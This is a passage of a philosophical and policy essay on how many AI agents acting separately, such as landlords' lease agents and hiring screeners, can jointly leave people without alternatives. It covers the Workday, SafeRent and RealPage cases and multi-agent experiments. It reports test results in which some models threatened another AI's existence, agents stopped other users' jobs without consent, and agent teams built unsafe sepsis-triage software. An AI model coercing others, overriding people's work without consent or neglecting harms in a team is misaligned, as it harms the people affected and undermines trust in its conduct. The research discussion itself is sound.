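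Even with a fixed number of places, it matters whether the same people keep missing out. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared model makes this more likely, since a decent model will respond to new qualifications and experience. They also show that separate models can leave out the same person two years running, even when each reverses its ranking. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B misses out, and the same happens the next year if both rankings are reversed. Their doubt about shared models is fair in general, but a model that reuses old test results for 330 days gives people little chance to show that they have changed, so Creel and Hellman's argument is strongest against systems like that.

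### The Workday case and tenant screening

The best-known lawsuit about shared screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against a supplier of hiring software. He alleges that the company discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Craig Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

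In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group, and that customers choose and configure the features themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing on breaking up the group is due on 9 March 2027.

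The court hasn't decided whether the software discriminated, or whether it led different employers to refuse the same people. These questions can have different answers. Software that refuses 20 per cent of every racial and age group might still refuse the same individuals each time, and software that disadvantages older people at every firm could refuse different older people at each one. Workday's point about configuration is relevant to whether the refusals overlap, but it doesn't settle the question, because separately built models can still refuse the same people.

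Similar limits apply to the tenant-screening case *Louis v. SafeRent*. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the claim that SafeRent's scores disproportionately denied housing to Black and Hispanic applicants, particularly those with housing vouchers. The case ended in a $2.275 million settlement and a change to the algorithm, according to *Beyond Explanation* (2026). The change may have helped later applicants, but a settlement doesn't show how many people had nowhere else to rent.

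### What an investigator should measure

An investigator should follow people from one decision-maker to the next and count how many are refused everywhere they apply. She should group them by the number of applications they made, because someone who applied only once and was refused also counts as refused everywhere. She can then compare the share refused everywhere in each group with the share expected if the decision-makers refused people independently at their actual rates.

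An excess of shared refusals doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Ten landlords may all refuse an applicant because he wrecked his last flat. The investigator therefore needs independent evidence of who would have been a good tenant or employee, which is often hard to get. Where she has access to the models, she can run a sample of applications through screeners the applicants never tried, as the pymetrics study did.

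Counting suppliers is a poor substitute for checking whether systems refuse the same people. Bommasani and colleagues point out that one company's models can vary a lot, while different companies' models can refuse the same people. Pooling results across jobs can also hide disparities. Across all pymetrics jobs, the models recommended Black applicants about 90 per cent as often as white applicants, and American guidelines treat a figure below 80 per cent as a warning sign. But when the jobs were analysed separately, 10.6 per cent showed a statistically significant gap beyond that level.

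### When refusals force someone into what remains

Suppose all ten landlords in the earlier example have refused a woman, and an eleventh with a similar agent has a flat free. If the agents decide independently, she has an 80 per cent chance of getting it. If they are all more likely to refuse people with gaps in their rental histories, she almost certainly has such a gap, and her chance is 30 per cent. If they decide identically, she has no chance. How much the ten refusals should discourage her therefore depends on how the agents' decisions are related.

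If each application has a 30 per cent chance of success, five more would give her an 83 per cent chance of finding a flat. If each costs $50 and she has $250 and can search for a few more weeks, she has an acceptable alternative to giving up. If she has already spent her savings on fees, she may be unable to make those five applications. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes shared screening as a severe bottleneck that can shut people out of many opportunities at once. The money and time needed for further attempts contribute to that severity.

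Suppose the only place that will take her is a motel that charges twice the usual rent. By Cohen's test, she is forced to live there if her only alternative is sleeping in her car, but not if her sister has a decent spare room and is happy for her to stay. The exit ratio wouldn't reveal her problem, because 80 per cent of applicants can still rent normally, even though she can't.

A landlord who used a different model could make money by finding reliable tenants whom everyone else refuses. If several landlords did this, she would have a real choice. If only one did, she might be able to leave the motel, but he could charge her nearly as much as the motel does. He would then have some of the power of Hayek's spring owner, even though the other landlords' agents created that power by turning her away.

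## Why rules for each agent can miss the joint result

The simplest place to put a safeguard is inside each agent. A company that makes agents can write the same rule into all of them, and an inspector can check one agent without knowing what the others do. Suppose the rental town's council is considering three such rules:

1. Never threaten anyone.
2. Never leave anyone worse off than if you had not dealt with them.
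3. Never add to a harmful joint result.

### Trying the rules on 49 agents

As we saw at the start, all 49 agents that demand a household's records obey the ban on threats.

They also leave nobody they deal with worse off. In the earlier numbers, a household that signs gets a flat worth 50 points to it. If it had never dealt with this landlord, it would probably have signed a similar lease with another, also worth 50, or gone without a home, which is worth 5.

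The friend whose illness a tenant describes in her messages is worse off, but the agent never dealt with the friend. A rule forbidding agents to leave anyone worse off would protect the friend, but under that rule a landlord could hardly let a flat that another household also wanted, and the company selling pears next to Ann's apple stall would have to close.

Only the rule about joint results mentions what has gone wrong in the town. To apply it, the council has to say when a joint result is harmful. Suppose it chooses the point at which fewer than half of the households could avoid the condition. If d of the 49 landlords drop it, the exit ratio is

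(20 + 20d) / 1,000 = 0.02 × (1 + d).

If one landlord drops the condition, the ratio rises only from 0.02 to 0.04, and 24 landlords must drop it before the ratio reaches 0.5.

| Landlords who drop it | Exit ratio | Average value of a household's flat | Value of holding out | Forced to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 50.6 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.04 | 51.2 | 8 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.32 | 59.6 | 29 | Yes |
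| 16 | 0.34 | 60.2 | 30.5 | No |
| 24 | 0.50 | 65 | 42.5 | No |
| 49 | 1.00 | 80 | 80 | No |

The table covers the case where every household wants an open flat. The third column gives the average when households that don't get one sign with the condition, and the fourth gives the value of refusing the condition even if that means having no home.

The rule also treats identical leases differently depending on when they appeared. Suppose landlords added the condition one at a time. The first 25 would have obeyed the rule, since half the flats were still open, and the 26th would have broken it by copying them. He could fairly object to giving up a condition that 25 competitors keep. If the council instead holds all 26 in breach, 25 landlords have broken the rule without changing their leases.

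### When each landlord makes a small difference

When one landlord keeps the condition, each household loses 0.6 points on average, the difference between the first two rows. An agent might reasonably ignore an effect that small. But 49 times 0.6 is 29.4, the entire average loss per household compared with a town where every flat is open.

Jonathan Glover described the same arithmetic in a 1975 essay on whether it matters what one person does. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Likewise, the landlord's 0.6 points from each of 1,000 households add up to 600 points, the same as taking 30 points from each of 20 households.

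Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that very slightly turns up the current on a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This seems right about the torturers, but they have no legitimate reason to press the button. A landlord has a lawful reason to want the records, so it takes more argument to show that his small contribution is wrong.

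Whether one landlord's decision makes a difference also depends on what we count. The average value of a flat rises steadily as landlords drop the condition, but by Cohen's test all 1,000 households are still forced to accept it until the sixteenth landlord drops it. A landlord who would be the fourth to drop it could therefore say that his decision frees nobody.

Shelly Kagan replies to this kind of excuse in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011). Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who buys one chicken probably doesn't affect the order, but she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average her purchase adds one chicken. Similarly, suppose a landlord thinks the number of the other 48 who will drop the condition is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 48. There is a 1 in 49 chance that exactly 15 do, in which case his decision would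 change the position of 1,000 households. On average, his decision therefore changes the position of about 20 households, which is also the number of flats he has.

Mark Budolfson objects that the chance of tipping the balance is often much smaller than this reasoning assumes. If each of the other 48 landlords independently has a 5 per cent chance of dropping the condition, the chance that exactly 15 do is about six in a billion. The landlord would then have almost no expected effect on whether households are forced. By dropping the condition, he would still give 20 households flats where nobody reads their messages, but an agent that looked only at the exit ratio might overlook that benefit.

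### What an agent knows and whom it serves

A landlord's agent may not know which of these situations it is in. It can read the other landlords' advertisements, but it can't easily tell what they will ask for next month, or whether any of them would follow its example.

The problem changes if the 49 agents are copies of one model with similar instructions. They will probably all decide the same way, so an agent might compare an exit ratio of 0.02 with 1 rather than with 0.04. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has a reason to make a choice because it is evidence of what others will do, if it doesn't cause them to do it.

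Even a well-informed agent may work for a landlord who would lose money by dropping the condition. Suppose the records save him €30 a month on each flat by reducing missed payments, and tenants would pay €20 a month more for an open flat. Dropping the condition would cost him €10 a month on each flat, or €200 across his 20 flats. An agent that dropped it without asking him would be disloyal, and if he found out, he could switch to another company's agent. If tenants would pay €40 more, he would gain €200 a month and wouldn't need a rule to make him drop the condition. Loyalty is less of a problem if the law bans the condition, because nobody expects an agent to break the law for its principal.

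The agents could try to solve both problems by talking. One could offer to drop the condition if 23 others did the same. But landlords are supposed to compete over lease terms, and rivals who settle terms together can breach competition law, even if tenants would like this particular agreement. The agents could also move on to discussing rents. Agreeing on a plan would bring the landlords closer to being what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team.

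### One agent each, or one for everyone

Experiments suggest that agents can produce poor joint results even when the people they act for are the ones who suffer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The study used five models and 77 scenarios, and by default ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers wanted their code merged before a deadline, or urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

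These are the results for two of Anthropic's models, with teams whose members could send each other messages:

| Setting and measure | Model | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
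| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Messages helped a great deal with the computing budget, where teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7 and 2 per cent of the best possible value. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without messages, compared with 69.5 per cent in matched runs with them.

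As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. By contrast, agents using OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other people's jobs without their consent roughly four to seven times a run. Another AI model judged whether people had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human judgements. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A rule against interfering would protect each person's jobs, but it might leave the group with less finished work.

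Instructions to individual agents sometimes solved the problem. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from about 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5, above the shared agent's 84 per cent. These instructions worked because somebody had already studied the joint failure and determined what each agent should do about it.

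House rules were less successful with group orders. Agents told not to override one another or check out early did better than before, but still much worse than the shared agent. A common failure was placing the order before reading someone's message. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 46 per cent succeeded without any change, and 73 per cent succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

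In the rental town, unlike in these experiments, the losers are tenants, whom the landlords' agents don't serve. Paliskara and colleagues' shared agent served everyone whose interests it had to balance. A single agent for all 50 landlords would serve only the landlords, and it could add the condition to the last 20 flats as easily as remove it from the others. If it added the condition, it would have the power of a sole owner in Hayek's example. A shared agent comparable to the one in the experiments would have to serve the tenants too, and the landlords have little reason to hire one.

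### Somebody else's job

Agents can also miss a joint harm when they work for the same principal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and missing a case was fatal.

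The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Nobody could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose how many cases to miss in order to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An agent's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to its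 behavior in a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the gap on the sepsis task comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each leave a problem to somebody else. They used another Claude model to check each run's records for whether any agent tested the complete software, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

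This is good evidence for their explanation, but not proof. The researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, and the model that checked the records had access to each run's outcome. The explanation worked less well for news recommendations, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

One remedy they tried closely resembles the council's rule about joint results. They told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. On the sepsis task, neither this nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down what safety required before dividing up the work.

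If this carries over to markets, making everyone responsible, as Young does, may not be enough to get anyone to act. But the programmers had a common goal and a manager who could appoint a safety lead. The landlords' agents have neither, and a landlord wouldn't normally let another landlord's agent rewrite his leases.

### What the companies tell their models

The published rules for current models give an agent some reason to consider the tenants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It says Claude should act for its principals while giving weight to other people's interests and avoiding broader harms. A Claude agent could therefore warn a landlord that tenants have almost nowhere else to go. But Claude should also respect a business's right to make reasonable product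 decisions without justifying them, and a lawful lease condition could easily look like such a decision.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's rules for its models on 29 October 2026. The rules now centre on five values. One is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). How much this covers depends on how an agent understands "consequences". One landlord's agent can foresee that 20 households will have to hand over their records. But the households lack alternatives because of what all 49 agents do, and an agent could consistently say that it was responsible only for its own 20 leases.

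Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the new version also turns a principle about controlling side effects into a default that users can override. He regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. It probably makes none for the tenants, because reading their messages is the landlord's goal, not a side effect.

Another of OpenAI's commitments comes closer to a rule about joint results. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves this and the other red lines unchanged. Suppose all 50 landlords screened applicants with the same OpenAI model, and it refused the same 200 households every time. That could count as scaled exclusion, even though each landlord was filling only 20 flats. OpenAI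 might also be able to notice the pattern, which no landlord's agent could see from its own applications.

The commitment is less useful against the lease condition, because the landlords will accept any household that agrees to that condition. The commitment would also be hard to apply if the 49 agents came from ten different companies, since each company would see only part of the market.

### Who still decides

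We could also ask how much say people have left. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, roughly groups whose members can settle a matter together. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

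In the rental town, any 24 of the 49 landlords could together let at least half the households avoid the condition, and no smaller group could. There are about 63 trillion such groups, so no particular landlord is indispensable. None of the groups includes a tenant.

If the landlords let their agents choose the lease terms, the minimal coalitions stay the same size but no longer contain any people. If all 49 then use one company's agent and let that company set the terms, the company can change all their leases by itself. This would be a step towards what Moon and Boudreaux consider the end state of the process, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

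The measure would detect both changes, which someone looking at one agent at a time would miss. But it wouldn't detect the problem the tenants are complaining about. If 49 human landlords had set the condition themselves, people would have made every decision and the exit ratio would still be 0.02. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. In the town, 49 landlords could meet that minimum by approving their agents' leases.

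In one account of how AI reduces human agency, an AI system can shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. This mechanism does affect tenants. If a household's search agent never lists the 20 open flats, the household still makes the final choice, but only among leases with the condition.

### What rules for individual agents do well

None of this is a good reason to drop the ban on threats. As Askell and colleagues acknowledge, clear rules are more transparent and predictable than judgement, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to talk a model into behaving badly. An inspector looking for a breach of the rule about joint results would need all 50 leases and an estimate of how many households want to avoid the condition, and would have to decide how few exits are too few. A landlord trying to obey the rule would need much of the same information.

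Models have also threatened others in tests. In one experiment, a model needed another AI to do a simple office task, and the other AI refused. Nobody told the model to apply pressure. Four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened the other AI's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, whereas two of Anthropic's models did so in one of 60. The experimenters had chosen a situation likely to produce threats, so these figures don't show how often models make them in ordinary use, and the target was an AI, not a tenant. But when the instructions said not to coerce, none of the models made such a threat. A rule this simple and effective is worth keeping, even though it doesn't also solve the problem with the leases.

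The rule against leaving people worse off is also useful. Suppose a landlord's agent keeps adding charges until a household would have been better off never dealing with that landlord. The rule would forbid this even if the agent made no threat. An inspector could establish the breach by looking at only that household and landlord, though she would have to estimate what the household could have found elsewhere.

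The agents in the town can produce a bad result while passing every check on their conduct, just as sellers can keep prices high without threatening anyone. Some people would still say that these two rules are enough. On Nozick's view, the checks haven't missed anything, because each landlord acted within its rights, and a council that forced 24 of them to drop the condition would be interfering with people who had wronged nobody. Better rules for the agents wouldn't settle whether Nozick is right.

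## Choosing rules that protect people's options

The council could leave the agents as they are and change the options households have. It wouldn't need to show that anybody had coerced the households, because Cohen's test and the exit ratio depend only on people's alternatives. But it would have to decide what it most wants to change, since a remedy that gives tenants an acceptable alternative may still leave most of them with an agent that reads their messages.

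### Guaranteeing a way out

Suppose the council takes over the leases of 200 flats and sublets them without the condition. The exit ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.22. If all the households apply, though, each is still forced to accept the condition. By the earlier numbers, holding out is worth 5 + 75 × 0.22 = 21.5 points, and anything below 30 is particularly bad. Reaching 30 would take 334 open flats.

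The council could instead promise a plain but decent room, worth 35 points, to any household that refuses the condition and finds nothing else. Here is how the remedies compare when every household would like an open flat:

| Remedy | Average value of a household's home | Value of holding out | Forced to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 200 more open flats | 56.6 | 21.5 | Yes |
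| A room for anyone who asks | 50.6 | 35.9 | No |
| Both | 56.6 | 44.9 | No |
| A ban on the condition, if landlords change nothing else | 80 | 80 | No |

With the room available, nobody has to sign, but nearly everyone will, because a flat with the condition is worth 50 points and the room is worth only 35. The 200 flats give 200 more households privacy but leave the other 780 without an acceptable alternative.

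The promise of a room also has to be kept when many households need one at once. Fifty rooms are enough while few households refuse the condition, but if 300 refuse it and find no open flat, 250 will have nowhere to go.

The source of the 200 flats also matters. If the council builds them, the town has 1,200 flats for 1,000 households. Once the 220 open flats are full, 780 households remain for the other 980 flats, so a typical landlord has about four of his 20 flats empty. If the rent is €900 a month, the empty flats cost him €3,600, while the records save him €480, or €30 on each of the 16 flats he has let. He therefore has a reason to drop the condition, or at least to charge less to tenants who accept it. Converting existing flats produces the same exit ratio but doesn't put this pressure on him. However, building takes years, so it doesn't help a household that needs a home in March.

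### What a cash floor can do

A basic income, paid to people whatever they do, also gives them a way to leave. Philip Pettit argues for one in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007). An employer can bully a worker if he knows she can't afford to leave. If she could live without the job, he would have to treat her well enough to keep her. On this view, being able to leave protects her even if she never does.

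The largest American test so far comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit. It randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who got the larger payments were about 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour market, and worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less. They also earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. The researchers asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement. They could rule out even small improvements.

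That is disappointing for anyone who expected the money to help people leave bad jobs for better ones. Some people evidently used it to work a little less, which is also a kind of freedom. But the trial can't show whether Pettit is right about employers, because his argument is about how they behave when they know that all their workers could leave. The recipients were scattered among people who got very little, most employers couldn't know which workers were recipients, and the payments were temporary.

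In the rental town, cash alone would do little. If every household gets the same amount and there are only 20 open flats, 980 households will still end up accepting the condition, and the landlord with the open flats can charge more for them. Cash is more useful when there is a way out but it costs money. The woman whom ten landlords had refused could pay for another five applications, and a household could afford the train fare from a town where landlords don't ask for records.

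### Exits that exist only on paper

As Cohen points out in his doubts about workers' cooperatives, the rules of a capitalist economy let workers set up their own firms, but few can find the money. Anyone designing an exit can therefore greatly overestimate people's options by counting every exit the rules permit.

Elster's *From Here to There* (1989) asks why there are so few cooperatives if they are as desirable as socialists think. Lenders might be blocking them, or most workers might not want to run a firm together. These explanations call for different policies, and we can't tell them apart by counting cooperatives.

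Suppose the council gives tenants a right to buy their flats jointly and nobody uses it. The council could test whether money is the obstacle by arranging loans for a first group of 200 households and seeing whether they come forward. If they don't, it should ask them why before concluding that they are content, because some may have feared losing their savings. The right to buy adds nothing to the exit ratio until households have the money to use it.

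### Banning the condition in every lease

Banning the condition would raise the exit ratio to 1 without any new flats. It would also address the problem of a considerate landlord who drops the condition alone and attracts the tenants everyone else has turned away. An inspector could enforce the ban by reading each lease on its own.

The council would have to watch what landlords do instead. They wanted the records to avoid tenants who don't pay, and they will still have that aim. They could ask for a larger deposit, which keeps out people without savings, or raise the rent by the €30 they used to save. A household that would have paid only €20 a month for its privacy would then be €10 a month worse off.

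They could also start guessing. Agan and Starr studied a similar ban in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after it became illegal to ask about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received about 7 per cent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban and 43 per cent more after it. Some employers, no longer able to ask who had a record, probably assumed that black applicants did.

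The council should therefore judge a ban by who gets flats and on what other terms, rather than by whether the condition disappears from leases, which it almost certainly will.

### The RealPage cases

A regulator can restrict the tools that landlords use to choose their terms instead of banning a particular term. The main test of this in housing concerns RealPage, a Texas company that is the largest supplier of rent-setting software to American landlords.

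The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, and added six property management companies as defendants the following January. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs used competing landlords' confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, to recommend rents. The government alleged that landlords had agreed to share this data, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use software they knew would align their rents. It also alleged that competing landlords discussed prices at RealPage's meetings, but the claim about aligned rents rests on each landlord's agreement with RealPage and doesn't require the landlords to have talked to one another.

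*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that the government and RealPage settled in November 2025 and that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. RealPage generally may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, and any limit the software places on rent increases must apply equally to decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

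According to Fortune (2025), RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in the government's case, and landlords never had to follow its software's suggestions. But if most landlords accept most recommendations because doing so makes them money, tenants face the same rents as they would if landlords had no choice.

Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, objects that the deal still lets landlords use the same software with public data. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," he said, according to Common Dreams. He is right that prices can stay high without confidential data, since the language models in the pricing experiments kept prices up after seeing only what their rivals charged. But if a program uses only public data, it's harder to say what landlords agreed to share, and the Sherman Act requires an agreement.

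Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settlements don't establish that the software raised anyone's rent. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court hadn't decided who was right.

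Some states are still suing. When the judge approved the federal deal, North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. That may be enough to affect rents across those cities. But to know whether tenants were forced to pay those rents, we would also need to know whether they could have got a flat priced without RealPage, and at what rent.

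None of this would help the tenants in the rental town, because their landlords' agents share no confidential data and have no common supplier. Each agent can see from public advertisements that other landlords ask for message records, and the federal settlement leaves even RealPage's own customers free to look at such advertisements.

### New York and California

In 2025 two states passed laws aimed more directly at pricing algorithms. New York's law made it illegal for landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means collecting data from two or more landlords, analysing them and recommending rents or other lease terms. The law applies even if the data are public and the landlords have no agreement with one another, so it can reach parallel conduct as long as the landlords take advice from such software.

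The state can't enforce the provision for now, because RealPage sued and Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked it on 29 September 2026 (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). She held that a rent recommendation is commercial speech even when software generates it. A law that restricts commercial speech must fit its purpose reasonably well, and she thought RealPage was likely to show that this one doesn't, though she called it a "close call". RealPage had argued for the stricter test that applies to other kinds of speech (*Memorandum of Law in Support*, 2025). The state's attorney general has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

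A ban on the lease condition itself would probably be easier to defend. It would restrict what landlords can demand from tenants, and a software company could still recommend whatever it liked.

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting the price or commercial term the algorithm recommends. The law makes it easier to start a case because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

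Neither prohibition applies to purely parallel conduct, because one requires a conspiracy and the other a coercer. The law doesn't define "coerce", so a court may have to decide whether the word covers a supplier who charges landlords more if they reject its recommendations. Either way, the relevant pressure would be on landlords to adopt a recommendation, while the pressure in the rental town is on tenants.

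Here is what each rule would do about 49 landlords who added the condition separately:

| Rule | What the state has to show | Does it reach the 49? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal settlement with RealPage | RealPage broke the terms, for example by using rivals' nonpublic data | No |
| New York's provision, if the state can enforce it | Landlords followed recommendations from software that draws on several landlords' data | Only if they used such software |
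| California's law | A conspiracy, or someone who coerced another person to adopt a recommendation | No |
| A ban on the condition | A lease contains it | Yes |

### Testing a seller's prices

Sellers can be audited for swap regret even if they have no agreement and share no software. Swap regret is the profit a seller gives up by not replacing certain prices with better ones. As we saw, if every seller's average swap regret shrinks to zero, prices must become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues credit two earlier groups of researchers with the idea of testing sellers this way.

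Suppose an inspector obtains 1,000 days of a shop's prices, along with its costs and its rival's prices. The shop charged €90 on 600 days and earned €20 a day on average. Had it charged €70 on those same days, it would have earned €50. On the other 400 days it charged €60 and earned €45, and the best alternative would have earned €47. Its average swap regret is

(600 × €30 + 400 × €2) / 1,000 = €18.80 a day.

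If the permitted level is €5, the shop fails. The inspector doesn't have to find a threat or read anyone's emails, and the shop could pass by charging whatever price would have been most profitable.

The main weakness is that every seller has to pass the audit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that one seller picking its prices at random from a fixed list can be enough to keep prices high, so a regulator who audited only learning algorithms, or exempted small firms, might miss the seller responsible. An inspector who doesn't know a seller's costs could also mistake a high price for a competitive one.

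An audit wouldn't detect the condition in the rental town. A landlord who drops it loses €30 a month on each flat and gains €20 in rent. Keeping it is his most profitable option, so he has no regret. All 49 landlords would pass, and so would a landlord who charged a very high rent only because there were no spare flats. The audit is useful where sellers could profitably undercut one another and don't, but it doesn't detect harm from terms that are profitable to keep.

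### Tenants who bargain together

The 980 households could also ask their agents to negotiate as a group. If they all refused the condition, each landlord would lose €18,000 a month in rent to protect €600 in savings. Such a refusal has always been hard to organise, because each household is safer if it signs early and has little reason to trust 979 strangers not to sign.

Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could remove this obstacle. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle conflicts by private deals if bargaining is cheap enough. Usually it isn't, because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs too much. Agents could do most of this almost instantly. In one of Krier's examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the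 agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition and name a single price for accepting the increase.

In the rental town, such bargaining could also include people who are affected by a lease but not party to it. A tenant's friend who doesn't want the landlord's agent to read about her illness could have her own agent object, if she knew that the tenant was about to sign.

But even if bargaining is easy, the condition might remain. Tenants would pay €20 a month to remove it and it is worth €30 to a landlord, so they can't agree on a price. Tenants may offer so little partly because they are poor. A tenant with €20 left at the end of the month can't offer €40 for her privacy, however much she values it. Suppose instead that the law gave her a right to private messages, which the landlord had to buy. She might refuse to sell for less than €60, and he wouldn't pay that, so the condition would disappear.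 The same people bargain freely in both cases, but the outcomes differ because of what each side owned at the start.

Krier anticipates part of this objection. He proposes that some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, go to a vote in which everyone counts equally regardless of wealth. In the town, 1,000 households would outvote 50 landlords. But somebody has to decide which questions go to a vote and which go to the highest bidder, and landlords and tenants will disagree about which method applies to the lease condition. A vote that binds the landlords who lost is also hard to distinguish from the council's ban.

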